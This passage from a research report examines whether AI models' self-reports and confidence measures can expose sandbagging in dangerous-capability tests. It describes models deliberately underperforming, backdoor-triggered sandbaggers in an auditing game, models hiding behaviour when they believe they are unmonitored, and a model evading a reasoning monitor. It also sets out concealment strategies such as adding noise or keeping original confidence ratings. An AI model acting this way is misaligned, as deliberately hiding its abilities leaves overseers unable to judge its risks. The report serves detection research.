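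The effect disappears if the model is well calibrated, and a model needs very little insight to correct a constant bias. If it has learned that it succeeds half as often as it predicts, it can score a target of 30 per cent by aiming for 60. Barkan and colleagues mention several ways it might learn this, including feedback during the test, training data that contains research on overconfidence, and help from a person.

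The effect also disappears if the model can solve everything, because its high expectations are then correct. Van der Weij and colleagues' models hit their targets fairly accurately on questions that they could always answer. No model can expect to solve more than 100 per cent of the tasks, so the formula sets a minimum score. The strongest system on Terminal-Bench 2.1 solved 87 per cent of the tasks. If a system with that ability aimed for 30 per cent and failed tasks at random, it would score at least 26 per cent, however overconfident it was. For this reason, Barkan and colleagues recommend that regulators use tests with some tasks that are certainly beyond current models.

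They also suggest that sandbagging by the models they tested would be easy to detect, which is too optimistic. A threshold set at Llama Scout's score would also flag an honest model that is less capable than Llama Scout. A low score is suspicious only if testers have other grounds to expect a higher one, such as the model's size or its results on similar tests. And if a model fails certain tasks out of a habit learned in training, it may not be aiming for any score, in which case its overconfidence cannot make it miss a target.

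### Scoring worse than a guesser

The second clue comes from psychologists who examine people suspected of faking memory or sight loss. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) describes a test for people who claim to be red-green colour-blind. On each trial, the person sees a red square and a green square and has to pick the green one. Someone who cannot tell them apart will be right about half the time, and has about a 3 per cent chance of getting 40 or fewer right in 100 trials. A score far below 50 therefore suggests that the person can see the difference and is avoiding the right answer.

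Avoiding the right answer makes d′ negative. If a model with a d′ of 2 reverses every answer, its hit rate H becomes 1 − H, its false-alarm rate F becomes 1 − F, and d′ becomes −2. The minus sign shows the avoidance, and the size of d′ still shows how much the model knows.

A model can hide this by reversing only some of its answers. If it reverses half of them at random, both rates are 50 per cent and d′ is 0, which looks like ignorance. If it reverses a quarter, d′ is 0.88, which looks like an honest but weaker model. The test can therefore detect only a model that reverses clearly more than half of its answers.

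Many people who fake an impairment are more careful than that. In the laboratory studies that Orthey and colleagues cite, the test detected between 40 and 60 per cent of people told to fake one and correctly cleared about 95 per cent of honest performers. Roughly 40 per cent of the fakers picked wrong answers on purpose, but 45 to 50 per cent mixed right and wrong answers to look like guessers.

People are poor at imitating chance, which gives testers another way to detect faking. When people try to produce a random series of two options, they switch about 60 per cent of the time instead of 50. Orthey and colleagues asked students to fake colour-blindness, then compared those who had tried to answer randomly with simulated guessers. Counting switches between right and wrong answers separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.69, far too low to show that any one person was faking. When the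 coloured squares varied in transparency, the switch count no longer did significantly better than chance, but checking whether right answers went with stronger or weaker colours did, with an AUROC of 0.70.

Scores below chance appear to be rare among patients. Erdodi (2023), in *From "below chance" to "a single error is one too many"*, found none among 470 patients who took two recognition tests, and argues that requiring a below-chance score to call a result invalid lets most people with invalid results pass. More than 95 per cent of the patients who passed every validity check had a perfect score, so Erdodi treats a single error as a warning sign. Testers of language models could likewise include questions that any competent model can answer, but these would catch only a model that fails easy questions as well as hard ones.

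Using several tests also helps. *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009) compared three tests in 1,032 people with alleged brain injuries, toxic exposure or chronic pain. People were more likely to score below chance on at least one of several tests than on a single test, and below-chance scores were more common on sections that looked harder than on sections that looked easy. People may feel safer giving wrong answers when a test looks difficult.

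### Below-chance tests on language models

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the clinical method to three small models, using ten-option questions so that guessing would get 10 per cent right. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects under four kinds of prompt, making 24,000 trials in all. One prompt told the model to underperform deliberately, as if it were much weaker. Cacioli had decided in advance that the method would be worth pursuing only if at least three of the 12 model-subject combinations scored clearly below chance.

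None did, and the lowest accuracy was 15.6 per cent, for Llama-3-8B on law. The table shows results for two of the subjects, including results for a prompt that asked for the answer least likely to be correct.

| Subject | Model | Normal prompt | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6% | 54.8% | 2.4% |
| Economics | Llama-3-8B | 49.2% | 30.0% | 24.7% |
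| Economics | Phi-3.5-mini | 52.2% | 51.2% | 3.0% |
| Law | Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.0% | 30.6% | 12.0% |
| Law | Llama-3-8B | 26.4% | 15.6% | 15.1% |
| Law | Phi-3.5-mini | 27.4% | 23.8% | 8.4% |

Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction to underperform, so their results are better evidence about obedience than about the clinical method. They could avoid right answers when told exactly how. Qwen scored 2.4 per cent on economics, or about 4 correct answers out of roughly 167, where guessing would give about 17. Llama tried to underperform but stayed above chance under every prompt.

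When a question has ten options, avoiding the right answer takes much less knowledge than finding it. A model that can rule out one option on every question can score zero by choosing the option it ruled out, even if it has no idea which of the other nine is right. A score below chance on such a test shows that the model knows something about the answers, but not that it could have passed. With two options, ruling one out is the same as knowing the answer, so two-choice questions are better for testing whether a model could have passed.

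When Llama was told to underperform, it tended to choose particular answer letters, whatever the question. It chose E or F 58 per cent of the time. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy was 32.7 points higher than under the normal prompt.

The wording of the options might have made E and F attractive, so Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, repeated the experiment with the options rotated. Llama chose E 51.2 per cent of the time before the rotation and 49.9 per cent after. With the options rotated, its accuracy was 72.1 per cent when the right answer was at E and 4.3 per cent when it was at A.

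These figures also show that Llama's answers depended partly on the content. If it had chosen E half the time regardless of the question, it would have been right on about half the questions where E was correct, but it was right on 72 per cent. Its answers to individual questions also support this. After the rotation, it kept the same letter on only 37 per cent of the questions, below the 50 per cent that Cacioli had set in advance as evidence of a fixed position habit. On 20 per cent, it chose the same content under its new letter.

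The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. Both experiments used the same questions and the same three models, with settings that should make the answers repeatable. But E's share of Llama's answers rose from 31.8 per cent in the first experiment to 51.2 per cent in the second, and Phi's bias towards J appeared only in the first, so some detail of the set-up must have changed.

A position habit can also produce a below-chance score, the signal used in the clinical test. If most of the right answers had been at A, Llama would have scored below chance without deliberately avoiding them. Testers therefore need to spread the right answers evenly over the positions before interpreting a low score.

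In *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, Cacioli (2026) gave two Llama models six instructions to do badly. One told them to work out the most likely correct answer and then choose a different one, which should push scores below chance. Instead, one model chose option I on 99.9 per cent of the questions and the other on 87.4 per cent, so their accuracy was close to chance. Both models also chose I every time when shown only the answer-format instructions, without a question. The models probably failed to carry out the two steps because they had no room to reason, and fell back on a default answer.

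Counting how often a model picks each letter would have easily exposed Llama, and it requires no access to the model's internals. But like the screen for uninformative choices, it can show that answers carry little information but not why. Cacioli also warns that a more capable model might choose its wrong answers by content, which letter counts would not reveal. All the models in these studies were small and had to reply with a single letter, so the results are a poor guide to what a current model would do with time to think.

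### An auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a more realistic test, run by the UK AI Security Institute with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to perform below their ability unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger, which let the red team prove that the ability was still there. The other three did not underperform on purpose, though some had harmless quirks that could look suspicious. A blue team then had to identify the sandbagging models. The tests included reasoning puzzles, programming, science questions and hacking challenges.

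In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. In the second phase, it had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows the blue team's estimated probability that each model was a sandbagger.

| Model | What it really did | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
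| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest effort | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest effort | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest effort | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified only one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, whereas tossing a coin would get two or three right on average. After the first phase, it judged Cedar to be the only model fit for deployment. The probabilities are likely somewhat exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90 per cent for a sandbagger and at most 50 per cent for an honest model. The team had done better in a practice round with simpler models, where it caught one of the two sandbaggers and accused no honest model.

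Yew shows that a model can set off the kind of alarm that the undershooting argument relies on without sandbagging. It was a copy of a small model that the blue team already knew to be harmless, but the red team had made it look larger. The blue team expected more from a model of that size and took its ordinary mistakes as signs of sandbagging.

Questioning the models did not help the blue team identify the sandbaggers. The team chatted with the models and used adversarial prompts to try to get them to incriminate themselves, but analysis after the game showed that the sandbaggers did so no more often than the honest models. Taylor and colleagues suggest that training may have given Cedar and Oak a reflex to underperform without any understanding that they were doing so. If so, the models could sincerely deny sandbagging.

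In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) give further reason to suspect this. They reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of these models believed anything different from what they said. They also found that Llama 3.3 70B, from which the red team had made both Cedar and Oak, is unreliable at reporting on itself. The failure to get a confession may therefore be weak evidence about a model that sandbags knowingly.

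Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models whose written reasoning shows that they know what they are hiding. Two of them do badly on mathematics questions in English but perform normally in any other language, and deny this when asked directly. A tester who thought to repeat a question in French would learn more about these two models than one who asked them about their ability.

Lie detectors did not solve the problem either. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so chance is 0.5. When ordinary versions of the same models lied because a prompt told them to, the detectors' typical scores were between 0.81 and 0.85. On the 13 trained models, detectors that used token probabilities or internal activity fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A detector that read the models' written reasoning reached 0.82,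 but it had an advantage because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the secret.

Brief training worked much better than questioning. In the second phase of the auditing game, the blue team trained models on a single correct solution to one task from a test, then gave them the whole test. Cedar's performance rose above the level it reached with its hidden trigger, which is how the team caught it. Oak's rose by about 35 percentage points on the hacking challenges, but only in an analysis after the game, because the team had run out of time.

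Restoring a model's performance is easier than proving it was sandbagging, because honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on the science questions, and the blue team still suspected it of sandbagging. A tester who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to determine whether a gain came from hidden ability or better guidance.

This approach requires a correct solution to a task of the same kind, which may not exist for open-ended research. Training on other kinds of task did not improve Oak's hacking score. Taylor and colleagues also caution that a model that sandbags to protect a goal of its own might resist the training, so it may be harder to restore than models with an artificial trigger.

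They list self-evaluations and calibration among the methods they did not try, so the game does not show whether Cedar's or Oak's confidence ratings would have revealed that either model was underperforming on purpose.

### Why good confidence ratings do not prove honesty

Signal detection theory shows how such a test could fail. Model A from the customer-review example has a d′ of 2 and an M-ratio of 1. If it lowers its accuracy from 84 to 69 per cent, the level of a model with a d′ of 1, its M-ratio will depend on how it does this.

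| What the model does | Accuracy | High confidence when right | High confidence when wrong | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a full effort and rates honestly | 84% | 59% | 14% | 1 |
| Adds noise to its evidence, then answers and rates from the result | 69% | 45% | 22% | 1 |
| Reverses 22% of its answers and gives those low confidence | 69% | 56% | 6% | 2.5 |
| Reverses 22% of its answers but keeps its original ratings | 69% | 57% | 41% | 0.67 |

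The model that adds noise gets a perfect M-ratio. If it stated its confidence as a probability, it could also be perfectly calibrated. On every measure based on its answers and ratings, it is identical to an honest model with half its d′ and excellent insight.

The model that gives low confidence to its reversed answers is the easiest to catch, because it still reports its confidence honestly. But an M-ratio of 2.5 does not prove that a model is underperforming on purpose, since mixing easy and hard questions can also push M-ratio well above 1.

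If the model keeps its original ratings, it looks like an ordinary model with mediocre insight. Its M-ratio of 0.67 is within the 0.65 to 0.90 range that Servajean and Servajean measured in models with no known reason to sandbag.

AUROC, meta-d′, M-ratio and meta-I all use the same record of answers and confidence ratings, so two models with identical records get the same scores, even if one is giving wrong answers or false confidence ratings on purpose. Using these measures requires assuming that a model answers and reports its confidence honestly, which they cannot establish.

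A model could behave differently when it believes someone is watching, so honesty on harmless tasks, where testers already know what it can do, may not show that its reports on dangerous tasks can be trusted. Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Propensities Please*, mostly using models they had instructed to pursue a hidden goal only when sure that nobody was monitoring them. None of the 13 ordinary models they first tested reliably behaved this way unprompted. One of the instructed models, Kimi K2.6, played a sales assistant whose customer asked about a product's drawbacks. When a memo stated that monitoring was off, the model withheld the drawbacks in only 11 per cent of conversations, often disclosing them because it suspected a trap. After the researchers trained it on invented documents that made the memo believable, it withheld them in 90 per cent.

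A tester could use this method to look for concealment in other models. If a model behaves worse once it believes nobody is watching, that is evidence that it was hiding something. Haroen and colleagues warn that a model whose behaviour stays the same may still be hiding something, because the training may have failed to convince it that nobody is watching.

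## What a self-report can add to a dangerous-capability evaluation

AI developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it and why they decided to release it. Two cards from September 2026, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, show what these companies accept as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

### What developers count as evidence

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with the "High" and "Critical" danger levels in the company's Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI tests for this partly with four sets of questions about laboratory work and compares the scores with those of human experts. In cybersecurity, OpenAI also had Astra attack real, well-defended software while experts watched but gave no advice. Astra produced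 a working attack on a browser after 29 hours and adapted it to the official release in another 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical level.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them lists automated tests, expert red teaming (attempts to get dangerous help from the model), uplift trials (which measure how much the model helps people) and outside assessments. To judge whether the model could replace Anthropic's researchers, the company gives most weight to its staff's experience working with it. METR, an independent evaluator, examined the same area using scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and a few tests of its own.

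Dangerous-capability evaluations can also draw on comparisons with other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 similarly compares that model with the company's larger models.

None of this evidence is the model's own estimate of what it can do. OpenAI does not use such an estimate to assess Astra's biological, cyber and self-improvement abilities, nor does Anthropic use one to assess whether Mythos 5.1 could help make chemical or biological weapons or automate AI research. People's impressions do count as evidence, although METR treats them warily. Anthropic's technical staff estimated a roughly fourfold productivity gain from an earlier model, which METR suspects was too high.

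A model's lack of self-knowledge does affect one of Anthropic's decisions, which is whether the model has reached the company's higher biological threshold, CB-2. That threshold applies to a model that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 below it partly because of "poor technical calibration", meaning that the model gives estimates without expressing doubt and makes plans that ignore stated limits on staff or laboratory space. If a model judged its own plans better, the case for keeping it below the threshold would be weaker.

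A self-report might help when a model fails a test, because the failure doesn't prove that the model can't do the task. OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting, longer attempts or further training might bring out abilities that the tests missed.

### How much one answer is worth

Suppose testers believe that a model can do 100 of 1,000 dangerous tasks but don't know which ones. They ask the model about each task, and it answers "I can" for 80 per cent of the tasks it can do and 50 per cent of those it can't. It therefore answers "I can" for 530 tasks, of which it can do 80, or 15 per cent. It answers "I cannot" for the other 470, of which it can do 20, or 4 per cent.

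In general, if p is the probability before asking, a is the share of doable tasks that get a particular answer, and b is the share of the other tasks that get it, then

P(can do it, given the answer) = p a / (p a + (1 − p) b)

The figures in this example are realistic. A yes-or-no report with a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 50 per cent has an AUROC of 0.65, close to the 0.64 of the best in-advance estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected on hard programming tasks.

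Suppose that training has taught the model to answer "I cannot" to some share of questions about dangerous tasks, whether or not it can do them. It answers the rest as before.

| Share of questions that get "I cannot" regardless | Probability after "I cannot" | Probability after "I can" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 15.1% |
| 50% | 8.2% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 9.7% | 15.1% |
| All | 10% | Never given |

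If the model always answers "I cannot", the probability that it can do the task stays at its initial 10 per cent. A habit of answering "I cannot" doesn't make an occasional "I can" weaker evidence of ability. If the model answers "I cannot" more often for tasks it can do than for tasks it can't, a denial should raise suspicion. For example, if it gives that answer for 90 per cent of the tasks it can do and 50 per cent of the others, the probability rises to 17 per cent after a denial.

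A real attempt is better evidence than a self-report, but mainly when it succeeds. Suppose there is a 10 per cent probability that a model has an ability, and a test would reveal that ability four times in five. A failed test lowers the probability to 2.2 per cent, which is not much lower than the 4.3 per cent after an honest denial. A failure and a denial together would lower it to 0.9 per cent if the errors in the test and the report were independent. They probably aren't, because a model that has learned to avoid a subject may fail the test and deny the ability for the same reason.

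### Choosing which tasks to run

Long tests are expensive, so testers have to choose which tasks to run. OpenAI, for example, let Astra use up to 64 subagents (copies working in parallel) to attack the browser and an operating system. The companies now choose tasks by asking experts where an attacker would get stuck. A model could instead rank a long list of candidate tasks, or suggest some that the experts missed.

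In the example above, testing 100 tasks with the answer "I can" would reveal about 15 abilities, compared with 10 for tasks drawn at random. The gain is modest, but a wrong self-report would do little harm if testers also ran a random sample of the tasks with the answer "I can't". If the model fails all 60 tasks in such a sample, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it can do fewer than 5 per cent of the "I can't" tasks, at least under the conditions of the test.

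To use a model's self-reports to rank tasks in a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers need evidence that the model predicts better than chance which tasks of the relevant kind it is more likely to complete. Its bias, or general over- or underconfidence, doesn't matter for this use. Testers also need evidence that the self-reports add information beyond outside predictors that are easier to obtain, such as an older model's results.

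A self-report might help predict which of a model's failed tasks a stronger model would solve. On the security company Irregular's FrontierCyber test, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34, so Astra solved at least 52 that Sol had failed. Sol's pass-or-fail record could not distinguish those challenges from its other failures, and a useful self-report would save the most work in telling them apart.

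### Flagging a gap between predicted and observed scores

A model that predicts a high score and then gets a low one may be sandbagging. This gap would be a useful warning sign because the existing ones are weak. Astra's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent when OpenAI instructed it to underperform. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of the deliberate failures, compared with nearly 100 per cent for Sol. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

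Anthropic had a grader model read 800 transcripts from its own biological and cyber tests, and the grader rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. This provides some reassurance about clumsy attempts, but less about a model that can hide what it is doing as well as Astra did when instructed to.

Astra's score dropped by 16 points, but ordinary overconfidence can easily produce a gap that large between a model's predicted and actual scores. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success on command-line tasks by 13 to 15 points with no sign of sandbagging, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so by 37 points on harder programming tasks. The raw gap is therefore of little use for detecting sandbagging. Testers would first have to measure the model's usual error on similar tasks and subtract it. If that error were as stable as GLM-5.2's, an additional gap of 16 points on 400 questions would stand out clearly.

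If a model predicts a higher score than it gets, the gap is a reason to investigate, for instance with the brief training that exposed a sandbagging model in the auditing game. The absence of a gap does not show that the model is honest, because a model that hides an ability can also lower its prediction to match. To test whether the method works, researchers would need predictions from models with a known hidden ability and from honest models of similar strength, including some honest models with faults that lower their scores.

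### Standing in for tasks that nobody can run

Some tasks are too dangerous to test, so developers use harmless substitutes. OpenAI asks models to predict which variants of a gene-therapy virus will assemble properly and how viruses that infect bacteria will mutate. These substitutes are only loosely related to the real danger. OpenAI says it is hard to decide what score on its newest tests should cause alarm, and it surveyed 14 outside experts to help set the threshold. Anthropic plans to drop a test in which models design DNA fragments to get past gene-synthesis companies' screening, because it doubts that the results show whether the designs would work in a living cell.

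A self-report would be an even weaker substitute than a score on a harmless task, which at least records something the model did. To rely on a report alone, testers would need to know that the model's estimates are accurate on exactly this kind of task and that it doesn't tend to deny such abilities. They can't check the accuracy of its estimates without running some of the tasks.

Even honest denials leave too much risk when there are many tasks. If the model denied having 50 dangerous abilities, and there was still a 4.3 per cent chance that it had each one, we would expect it to have about two of them.

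An admission could be more useful, because developers already take precautions when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic says it is difficult to tell with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes its lower biological threshold, CB-1, but applies the safeguards for that level anyway. Where no test is possible, a credible admission could add to the case for safeguards. It would rarely be enough on its own, since in the worked example it raises the probability only from 10 to 15 per cent.

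### How many scored tasks it takes

Each role requires a measurement of the model's metacognitive sensitivity, and small tests measure it badly. A formula by Hanley and McNeil gives an approximate standard error. If A is the AUROC, m the number of tasks solved and n the number not solved, then

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m n)

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

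With 20 tasks solved, 20 not solved and an AUROC of 0.70, Q₁ is 0.538 and Q₂ is 0.576. These give a standard error of 0.083 and a 95 per cent interval of 0.54 to 0.86. The true AUROC could be barely better than guessing, or higher than nearly any measured on programming tasks.

Astra's published results illustrate how much existing cyber tests could reveal. OpenAI's system card gives no confidence estimates for these results, so the table uses an assumed AUROC of 0.70 throughout. Sandbox Bench tests whether models can break through software that isolates or filters other programs, and ExploitBench tests whether they can exploit known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine.

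| Test | Solved | Not solved | 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench | 10 | 12 | 0.47 to 0.93 |
| Made-up example | 20 | 20 | 0.54 to 0.86 |
| FrontierCyber | 86 | 140 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| Larger made-up example | 208 | 208 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| ExploitBench | 41 | 0 | Undefined |

FrontierCyber has enough challenges to make collecting self-reports worthwhile, and doing so would add one question before each challenge. Its interval is probably a little too narrow, because the formula treats the challenges as independent and several may involve similar software. ExploitBench can't be used to measure Astra's sensitivity, because Astra got full marks and there are no failures to compare with its successes. The seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges can't be used alone either, because Astra solved none of them.

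### Whether results on harmless tasks carry over

Testers could collect thousands of harmless tasks and assume that a model's estimates are equally good on dangerous ones. They would need a fairly large set of dangerous tasks to check that assumption. With 20 successes and 20 failures on each kind of task, even a fall in AUROC from 0.70 to 0.50 would not be statistically significant, because the margin of error on the difference is about 0.24.

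The assumption has some support. GLM-5.2's overconfidence was stable across two similar sets of command-line tasks, and people's metacognitive efficiency on one kind of task is linked to their efficiency on others. But small models' confidence was least informative on science questions. Many dangerous tasks are both hard and unlike those in models' training, and Liu and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that models are especially poor at predicting difficulty in either case.

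Short questions may also overstate how well a model can predict its own success. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on competition mathematics without letting it write out any reasoning. Its time horizon, the length of problem at which it succeeds half the time, was about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 for Sol, although the institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Switching off written reasoning may therefore no longer ensure that a model estimates its chances on a short task before solving it. A high AUROC on such tasks could reflect finished solutions, which the model won't have when it estimates its chances on a project lasting days.

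Red teaming for Anthropic comes closest to showing how a current model judges its own work on biological and chemical weapons. Reviewers found that the model offered optimistic plans and dismissed practical obstacles until challenged, then readily changed the plans. Some of its yield and dose figures were guesses. This suggests that overconfidence extends to dangerous biology, and that an estimate may depend on how hard the tester pushes. But the reviewers judged whole plans, so their findings don't show whether the model could rank tasks by its chance of success.

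Barkan and colleagues propose extending their experiments to dangerous abilities, such as writing harmful code that a monitor fails to notice. A direct test of transfer could use pairs of tasks that require the same technical steps but differ in subject, such as a harmless microbe and a dangerous one. If the model's success stayed the same across each pair but its stated confidence fell, the subject would be distorting the report.

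### How refusals distort the report and the score

When a model says "I can't help with that," it may lack the ability or it may have been trained not to use it. A tester therefore has to ask separately whether the model would do the task and whether it could do it if permitted. Even then, the model may have learned to give the same answer to both questions.

Refusals also distort the score. OpenAI has 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, and sets its alarm level at 80 per cent. Astra scored 63 per cent when refusals and evasive answers counted as failures and 90 per cent when they counted as successes. That works out to 38 right answers, 6 wrong answers and 16 refusals or evasions. OpenAI uses the higher score as a cautious upper limit. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that also tested Astra, leaves out refused questions,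 which would give 86 per cent here.

The choice has a much larger effect on apparent self-knowledge. Suppose Astra had estimated a 90 per cent chance of success for each of the 44 questions it answered and a 10 per cent chance for each of the 16 it avoided. Those estimates would not have distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

| How the 16 avoided questions count | Score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
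| As failures | 63% | 0.86 |
| Left out | 86% | 0.50 |
| As successes | 90% | 0.35 |

The same answers and estimates could appear to show excellent self-knowledge, no self-knowledge, or estimates that tend to be higher where the model does worse. The first figure actually measures how well the model predicts its own refusals. Leaving out the avoided questions is the most sensible choice for AUROC, but testers then learn nothing about those questions, which may be the most dangerous ones. If refusals counted as failures, a model that correctly expected to know 90 per cent of the answers would also appear to fall 27 points short, which could be mistaken for sandbagging.

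Developers reduce the problem by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained without the usual refusals. But Anthropic found that its helpful-only model still occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks, and suspects it was worse calibrated than the released version. Taylor and colleagues warn that training a model only to stop openly refusing may leave it underperforming in ways that are harder to see. In one OpenAI test of predicting the effects of mutations in a human protein, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40.

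Testers should therefore ask the ordinary and helpful-only versions the same questions and have both attempt the same tasks. If the ordinary version answers "I cannot" and the helpful-only version then succeeds, the denial probably reflects a refusal habit. If both deny the ability and both fail, they may still share a blind spot, because they share most of their training.
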